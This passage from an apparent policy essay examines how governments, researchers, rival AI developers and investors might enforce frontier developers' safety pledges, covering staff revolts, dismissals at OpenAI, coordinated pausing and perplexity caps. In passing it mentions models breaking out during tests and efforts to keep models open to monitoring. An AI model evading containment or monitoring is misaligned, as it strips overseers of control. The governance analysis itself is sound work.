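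Rivalry with China is a weaker argument against sanctions when only one developer has broken a pledge. If the government suspended OpenAI's next model for three months, Anthropic and Google would carry on, and most of OpenAI's customers would probably move to them instead of to a Chinese company. A fine would hardly slow anyone down. The argument is much stronger against halting the whole industry, so it protects developers most when several have broken the same pledge.

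An international trade ban on uncertified countries would have little effect without the United States and China, the leading AI powers, and Chatham House found that neither has shown much interest in the cooperation it would require. If the United States stayed out, the certified countries would have to give up most of the best models. They might also face retaliation, since Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. Washington could then offer tariff exemptions to countries that left the ban, as Bruges offered privileges to merchants who would break the Hansa's embargo.

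The EU is the most likely exception. Its market is large enough that a developer would lose a lot by leaving, and its law already allows fines, so it would not need to organise an embargo. The Commission has only had the power to fine these developers since August, and its first big case will show whether it is willing to use that power against an American company.

### How well could governments enforce pledges?

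Governments are in the best position to recognise a breach, because they can demand documents and make executives testify under oath. Customers and insurers have to rely on what a developer agrees to show them. But governments are less reliable at punishing only breaches. The Pentagon punished a developer for a restriction it disliked, and the FTC has threatened companies for complying with state law. A statute would reduce this risk if it allowed sanctions only when an independent body found that a developer had departed from its own published framework.

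Governments can hurt a developer, though not with SB 53's fines alone. Some sanctions also do much more harm than others to the country imposing them. A lawsuit costs a state little and may bring in money, but blocking a model would deprive the government's own hospitals and agencies of it, and a ban on chip exports reduces sales for the country's chipmakers.

Attorneys general can rely on one another more than countries can, because each has something to gain by joining a suit. No country has a comparable reason to give up American AI over a promise an American company made to the public.

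Governments that jointly punish a developer face much less antitrust risk than companies do, but other laws limit them. Under Judge Lin's ruling, officials can't use procurement rules to punish a company for its opinions, although the appeals court in Washington saw no retaliation in a closely related case. Federal law can override state law, and trade agreements may forbid some import bans. A sanction would be much easier to defend in court than Hegseth's was if the government named a specific pledge, proved the breach and offered the developer a way to repair it.

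## Could researchers refuse to work for a developer?

A frontier developer can't train a better model without researchers who know how, and there are few of them. Because they work inside the company, they may also know that it skipped a promised test long before a regulator finds out.

In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days the company reinstated its dismissed chief executive. Nobody has organised a similar threat over a safety pledge. In 2026, researchers who worried about safety mostly signed statements, argued with their employers or resigned one at a time.

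### Why developers compete for researchers

Competition has pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees' stock pay averages about $1.5 million.

In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宁明亮Seerning argues that developers bid for a researcher according to what they would lose if a rival hired that person. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and one researcher with a better method might save tens of millions in computing. Much of this knowledge comes from experience with very large training runs, which few companies can afford. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* counted only about 200 people in China who could lead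 large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

AI researchers change jobs easily. In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two famous researchers within three days, John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. In July, Lilian Weng resigned from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, citing exhaustion. Two days later there were reports that she was joining OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

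Money alone doesn't keep researchers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites. But Meta replaced nearly everyone who left, so a developer may survive steady resignations.

The median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years, which is mostly a sign of growth rather than high turnover. The company's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, and if that took a year, at least 60% of them must have joined within that year. The median would then be below one year even if nobody had left.

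Developers know they could lose people over safety. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best researchers. If so, researchers can influence a developer without resigning, as long as it believes they might resign.

### Threats and petitions

AI researchers and technology workers have acted together several times since 2018, but they have rarely threatened to stop work.

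| Action | Who took part | What they wanted | Threat to withhold labour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott of KAIST, 2018 | 56 researchers at other institutions | No autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Yes, all collaboration | KAIST gave assurances within days |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | An end to a Pentagon contract | No, though about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse |
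| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | 747 of 770 employees | Altman's return and the board's resignation | Yes, a move to Microsoft | Altman returned |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 1,000 Google employees | No use of its AI by the military | No | Google kept the deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 employees of several developers | US support for tools to slow AI | No | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request |

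The boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, came closest to the kind of sanction a coalition would need. In February 2018 KAIST opened a defence research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and Korean media reported that it would develop autonomous weapons. The signatories of the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

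KAIST denied that it had ever planned to build such weapons, and its president publicly promised that it would not. The researchers then called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). They had named the conduct they objected to and said in advance what would satisfy them, as a sanctioning coalition should. None of them depended on KAIST for a salary, so they gave up little by boycotting it. KAIST may also have given up little by agreeing to their demand, if it had no weapons projects to cancel. The researchers did not arrange for anyone to check whether KAIST kept its promise.

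In the spring of 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. They wanted Google to cancel it immediately and adopt a policy against future military work (Gizmodo, 2018). About a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

In June Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse the following March, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) found that Google had played the contract down as worth $9 million but expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The petition therefore cost Google substantial future business, though not immediately. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge from its website in February 2025.

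The OpenAI revolt was by far the largest real threat to withhold labour. The board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, apologised and signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive later that week.

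The OpenAI employees' threat to quit held largely because they had other jobs available. Microsoft promised to hire all of them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, which made leaving less risky. Because 97% of the staff had signed the letter, nobody had to fear leaving alone. Many also owned shares in OpenAI, so they had a financial reason to keep it from collapsing.

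But they helped to defeat a board whose job was to hold the company to its mission, and which could dismiss its chief executive. They weren't punishing a broken safety pledge. If researchers have enough leverage to force a developer to keep its pledges, they can also use it to protect the developer from the people who are supposed to enforce those pledges.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more signatories than OpenAI had employees in 2023, but signing it required much less of them. The signatories warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI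 also signed, so an employee risked little by joining them.

The statement may still be useful to a future coalition. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Researchers who privately fear that their company is moving too fast may say nothing if they think they are the only ones. They now have a list of colleagues who share at least some of their concern.

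### Why Google's staff lost in 2026

Google's employees tried again in 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 signed a letter against the deal, and the number later rose to around a thousand. Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes several reasons why employees had lost influence since Project Maven:

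- Layoffs across the technology industry had made workers less secure.
- Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had once used to organise.
- It never clearly told staff about the negotiations, and some hadn't even heard of the letter.
- OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual.

A researcher who wanted to avoid military work could have moved to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing, which gave Google a reason to value its Pentagon deal more than its employees' approval.

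Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, spent two months trying to stop the deal and later resigned. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* accuses powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their promises about AI ethics. His resignation is probably the clearest recent example of a researcher leaving over what he saw as a broken promise. But Google had publicly removed its weapons pledge more than a year before it signed the deal, so under the definition used here it had rewritten the pledge, not breached it.

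### Pressure inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers have had more success than Google's with less formal pressure. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

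It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies. Executives also had reason to shift after the attack on Hugging Face, when some regulation began to look inevitable. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, so people in Washington evidently thought the researchers had influence.

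On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, whom the press identified as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

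OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also told CBS News that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

The researchers replied eight days later with an open letter. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both claims.

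OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers also feared that the company might use the affair to justify ending its work with independent auditors. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. A developer has to be able to protect its secrets, and good intentions don't make every disclosure acceptable. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell auditors. Auditors learn a great deal from talking to staff, so this caution could make breaches of safety pledges harder to detect. OpenAI could reduce the problem by specifying in its audit contracts and staff rules exactly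 what employees may tell auditors.

### Should worried researchers leave?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he thought that Anthropic's efforts were genuine but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

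Coxon's resignation received far more attention than earlier ones. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this to its timing, after the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made the public more receptive. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that the heads of frontier developers called for a slowdown within days. But OpenAI, a rival of Coxon's former employer, had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and there is no sign that the resignation delayed it.

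David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in early October. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that his former colleagues were trying to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and not taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

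Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had also signed the KAIST letter, asked researchers who prioritised safety to leave the frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that one's own company must win the race because its rivals would behave worse, since every developer can make the same argument. Bengio is recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, so he stands to benefit if people take his advice.

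Bengio concedes that employees have good reasons to stay, chiefly that they have far more information and resources than the public. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported much of Coxon's warning but kept their jobs, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

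The argument for staying is that resignations leave a developer with fewer people who would object to a broken pledge. Suppose 20 people decide whether a model is ready for release, and eight of them would object if the company skipped a promised test. If those eight resign, the company can release the model with less argument. Their replacements will have joined knowing why the others left, so they are probably less worried. The developer becomes less careful, and outsiders lose eight people who might have told an auditor about the skipped test.

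However, staying helps only if managers act on what they hear. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), some described leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then didn't. Former employees can also do useful work elsewhere. Some have founded independent auditors such as AVERI, and a sanctioning coalition would need organisations like these.

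The argument for staying is much stronger for people who test models than for those who train them. Losing a safety tester may let a developer release its model sooner, while losing someone who runs pretraining could delay the next model. Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, but he left alone, in protest at the whole AI race rather than a particular breach. He also planned to leave the industry, so Anthropic couldn't win him back by correcting its conduct.

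Researchers could also stay and refuse only some of the work. Those who train models could stop working on the next one until the developer ran the test it had promised, while safety researchers carried on. The developer would lose work it needs but keep its most careful people, though it might dismiss those who refused.

### What makes a hiring boycott hard to sustain

Researchers could also punish a developer by refusing to join it. This is easier than resigning from it, since people who haven't joined have no shares in the company to lose. Academics could take part too. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, according to a count by *The Atlantic* that 钟 cites.

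Researchers who already work for the developer may have millions of dollars at stake. Companies usually release shares to employees over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the shares not yet released. A rival that wants a researcher badly enough can cover that loss, but a university or a nonprofit usually can't. The nonprofit LawZero recently won more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. All of that money would match OpenAI's average stock pay for only about 130 people.

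不懂经 notes that departing employees may also have to promise not to criticise the company if they want to keep shares they have already earned. OpenAI dropped such terms in May 2024 after an outcry. The most sought-after researchers are harder to retain this way, because they can negotiate favourable vesting schedules and are often already rich.

Another difficulty is that other people want the jobs. If 50 researchers turn down a developer, it can approach the next 50, who may be nearly as good. It may also find recruits who care less about its pledges. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission.

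Researchers also disagree about which developer deserves a boycott. Early in 2026 OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm SignalFire that 钟 reports. Some of them presumably thought Anthropic was safer, but it was also growing very quickly. Coxon made the same move and concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, not the risk of extinction. All of these people object to something a frontier developer has done, but they might never agree on which one to boycott.

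No published survey appears to cover whether researchers would resign from a developer, or refuse to join it, because it had broken a safety pledge. Surveys about their fears are a poor substitute, because researchers who think AI is dangerous may still work on it. In 2022 the typical machine learning researcher who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice as high, and he has stayed at Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

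### When AI does the research

Developers are also starting to need fewer people for the same work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work.

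A walkout would therefore do less damage than it once would have. Suppose that half of a developer's researchers stop work. If people lead all the research, output falls to 50% of its usual level. If AI leads 26% of the research and the remaining staff can supervise that share, output falls to 63%. If that share is 80%, output falls to 90%, which might hardly affect the developer. These estimates are very rough, because some researchers do work that nobody else could supervise.

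Automation could also temporarily concentrate power among fewer researchers. If a developer comes to depend on 50 people who direct thousands of AI agents, those 50 could stop its research by themselves, and they would be easier to organise than 1,000. But the developer could afford to pay each of them far more to keep working, just as a medieval city under embargo could offer generous terms to the first merchants who returned.

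One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making it harder to apply the kind of pressure that ended Google's work on Project Maven. If that is right, researchers who want to hold developers to their pledges should organise soon, while developers still need most of them.

### What a researchers' coalition would need

Researchers are better placed than any other group to recognise a breach, because those who run a developer's safety tests know which ones it skipped. But they may be unable to tell anyone outside the company, and the dismissals at OpenAI will make some of them more cautious. A coalition of researchers across several developers would therefore still need an auditor to announce a breach, so that no employee had to reveal a secret to trigger the sanction.

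Researchers could hurt a developer by refusing to work for it if enough of them acted together. In the earlier example, Anthropic gained $570 million by skipping a promised test. If each researcher who stopped work cost it $10 million in delays and wasted computing, one resignation would cancel less than 2% of that gain, and 57 would cancel all of it. About twenty times that many people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although they are spread across several companies.

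Many senior researchers can afford to go without pay for a few months, but junior ones may not be able to, especially if their visas depend on their jobs. In 2023 Microsoft solved this problem for OpenAI's staff by offering to hire them all. A rival developer might make the same offer after a breach, but it would gain from its competitor's trouble, and the researchers might end up somewhere no safer. A fund that paid researchers while they refused to work would leave them free to return once the developer had fixed the breach.

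The main weakness of a refusal is that researchers might not be able to rely on one another. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter threatening to quit, but they had a clear common interest then. To respond to a broken pledge, researchers could sign a promise like the one suggested for business customers, which would bind them only once enough colleagues had signed. They would agree to stop work on new models if an auditor found that the company had broken its pledge. Colleagues who didn't sign could keep working and still benefit if the company became safer.

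A union could help researchers refuse work, because it can pay members who stop work and negotiate rules that protect them. Google DeepMind's staff in London may soon have one. Two unions applied for a ballot there on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 people would be covered and that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

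Their main concern is military work, but they could ask for the same right when an auditor finds that Google has broken its Frontier Safety Framework. The law generally protects employees who act together over their working conditions more than it protects companies that jointly refuse to deal with another company. It is less clear whether a public promise about AI safety counts as a working condition, but a union contract that named the framework would make the claim much stronger.

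## Could rival developers or investors punish one of their own?

Rival developers resemble the Maghribi traders more closely than customers or insurers do, because they do the same work as a developer that breaks its pledge and can tell a serious safety test from a superficial one. Investors understand the work less well, but they supply money that developers need. Neither group is publicly known to have punished a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge.

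A dispute over Google's Gemini model shows how rivals could help judge whether a developer has kept its safety pledges. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic could have judged better than almost anyone whether the old model could improve that much.

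### What rivals could withhold

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum could suspend a member that broke a pledge and leave it out of joint research.

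Withholding warnings would be a dangerous punishment, though. If Google discovered a trick that made models help with biological weapons, and didn't tell OpenAI because OpenAI was suspended, the public would bear the risk. The Forum would do better to keep sending urgent warnings and instead withhold the right to advertise membership or help write standards. OpenAI could easily do without those privileges, unless business customers began to require their suppliers to be members.

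A rival can also punish a developer by breaking its own pledge. Suppose two developers have each promised to delay a model until they have tested it. One releases early and takes a hypothetical $3 billion of business from the other, which then releases early too and wins the business back. The first developer has gained nothing, so expecting this response might have deterred it. Nobody needs to organise the punishment, because the second developer has a financial incentive to carry it out.

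If each early release adds one percentage point to the chance of a serious accident, a rival that punishes an early release with one of its own adds as much risk as the original breach did. The threat also won't deter the first developer if it expects its rival to release early anyway.

Anthropic's safety policy already makes some of its restraint depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in two situations:

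- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions.

In a close race, one careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it says it might still pause in other circumstances. The argument is reasonable, but under this policy Anthropic could respond to a developer that broke its pledges by going ahead too, instead of punishing it. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Rivals may understand safety testing very well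 and still not know what happened inside another company.

Rival developers also have a motive to accuse one another. A customer that leaves OpenAI will probably go to Anthropic or Google, so either could profit from a false charge, like the merchant in Harbord's model who could claim compensation from an honest agent. A coalition should therefore have an auditor check a rival's accusation before deciding whether to impose sanctions. But rivals may hesitate to accuse one another of a fault they share, such as the break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July.

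### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to make restraint collective in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
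5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most because it means a developer that finds something dangerous no longer falls behind by admitting it. Karnofsky described a temptation at Anthropic to hide bad results, which this step should reduce. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of the scheme, and each would give outsiders a different way to respond to a developer that kept working.

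| Version | Who commits to what | Likely consequence for a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure |
| Agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under set conditions | Whatever penalty the agreement contains |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | The same, with the auditor's finding as evidence |
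| Law | Developers must test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities | Legal penalties |

Without a penalty, the scheme becomes more tempting to break as more developers join. If five developers pause for three months and a sixth doesn't, the sixth gains three months on all five.

The five could respond by resuming work, but that would end the pause, so a deposit would be safer. In the earlier example, Anthropic gained $570 million by skipping a promised test. If ignoring a pause were worth the same amount and the auditor caught half of all violations, each developer would need to deposit more than $1.14 billion, about six days of Anthropic's revenue.

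### The limits OpenAI proposed

OpenAI revived the idea of joint restraint in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

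In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. He suggested that developers adopt common limits and that each promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. They also argued that cautious developers needed shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,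 or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. A developer that broke a limit would avoid the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI described.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A developer could stay under the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

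A pledge to cap perplexity could leave a large loophole. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doesn't assume the same holds for the leading developers, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A developer that exploited this would still be keeping its pledge to the letter.

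Outright cheating would be easier to prevent. A developer might report the score of an older model or choose text that its model predicts unusually well, so an auditor should test every model on the same secret text. The auditor would also need access to unreleased models, since a developer could otherwise cross the limit in private.

### A regulator of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent body that could police such limits. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed copying FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and may call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards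 for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

The companies have not said what powers the authority would have over a member that broke its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong. A developer that the AI authority expelled, however, could keep selling its models. FINRA is also supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The developers wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They are now going ahead without it, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported.

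The authority could still help with the first of the five tests, recognising a breach, if its auditors published their findings. Rivals can certainly suspend a member without serious harm to themselves, and they might join in too eagerly, since each gains when a competitor loses business. For the same reason, a court could see a joint punishment as an attempt to weaken a competitor. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than many people assume, but shared standards are much easier to defend than a boycott. Rivals also have little they could withhold that would hurt a developer, except their own restraint, which they shouldn't abandon.

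### Refusing capital

Investors have much more to withhold. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It will probably have to raise more money from investors to meet its computing commitments.

Investors have so far been generous. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, so the offer price must have been about $83, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had estimated on 17 November.

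The sale shows how much demand a boycott would have to overcome. If funds that cared about safety had been going to buy a tenth of the shares and had refused, Anthropic would have needed to find other buyers for about $8 billion of shares, perhaps at a slightly lower price. The sale doesn't show how investors would respond to a broken pledge, because nobody had established that Anthropic had broken one.

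Investors also have to withhold money at the right time, because selling shares they already own to someone else takes no money back from the company. A lower share price makes future fundraising more expensive and stock pay less attractive to researchers, but Anthropic now has enough money to wait. Investors would have more influence if they paid in instalments, each conditional on an auditor finding no unrepaired breach.

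There is little evidence of how markets react to alleged breaches of safety pledges, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Mowshowitz did infer a reaction to slower growth, estimating from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue.

### Voting against the founders

Shareholders could instead try to change a developer from within, but they would struggle at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Even if every other shareholder supported a resolution on safety pledges, the founders could defeat it. Many of the strategic partners that own Anthropic shares hold a non-voting class. Alphabet's and Meta's founders also control most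 of the votes in their companies.

No shareholder resolution appears to have asked a frontier developer to account for breaking its safety framework. Past resolutions on AI concerned other problems. In December 2023, for instance, a request that Microsoft report on AI-generated misinformation won about a fifth of the shareholder vote.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to punish a breach from inside the company. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Dismissing directors for breaking a pledge would be a harsher penalty than most outside investors could impose. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

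### Suing over misleading statements

Investors can also sue a company that misled them about its safety precautions. US securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important and not to mislead investors, but it doesn't require a developer to have a safety framework or publish its test results.

Anthropic's October IPO filing has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the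 company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. This is largely because the law requires these disclosures to protect people who buy shares.

The warnings also protect Anthropic, because investors would struggle to claim they were misled about a risk the company disclosed. But US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. If Anthropic had skipped a promised test and warned only that it might fall short on safety, an investor would have a stronger case.

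In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. METR's review, published five days earlier, may have prompted the disclosure, but a company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason to be clear about this. Anthropic uses the same threshold to define the "highly capable" models covered by its conditional promises to delay, so those promises now matter much more.

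The rules for a lawsuit depend on when the company made the misleading statement:

- If it was in the documents for the share offering, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth when they sue, or what they sold them for.
- If the company made it later, investors must prove that it acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused their loss.

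If an auditor found that Anthropic had misdescribed its safety tests in the offering documents, and its shares then fell from $83 to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or more than $22 billion across the offering. That is about eleven times the largest fine Anthropic would face under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic could reduce the sum by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. If the shares stayed above $83, buyers could claim nothing, however serious the breach.

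Anthropic's safety policy could help investors prove that its directors knew about a breach. The company promises to update its board every quarter on reports that it may have broken the policy, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Investors could demand those records in a lawsuit.

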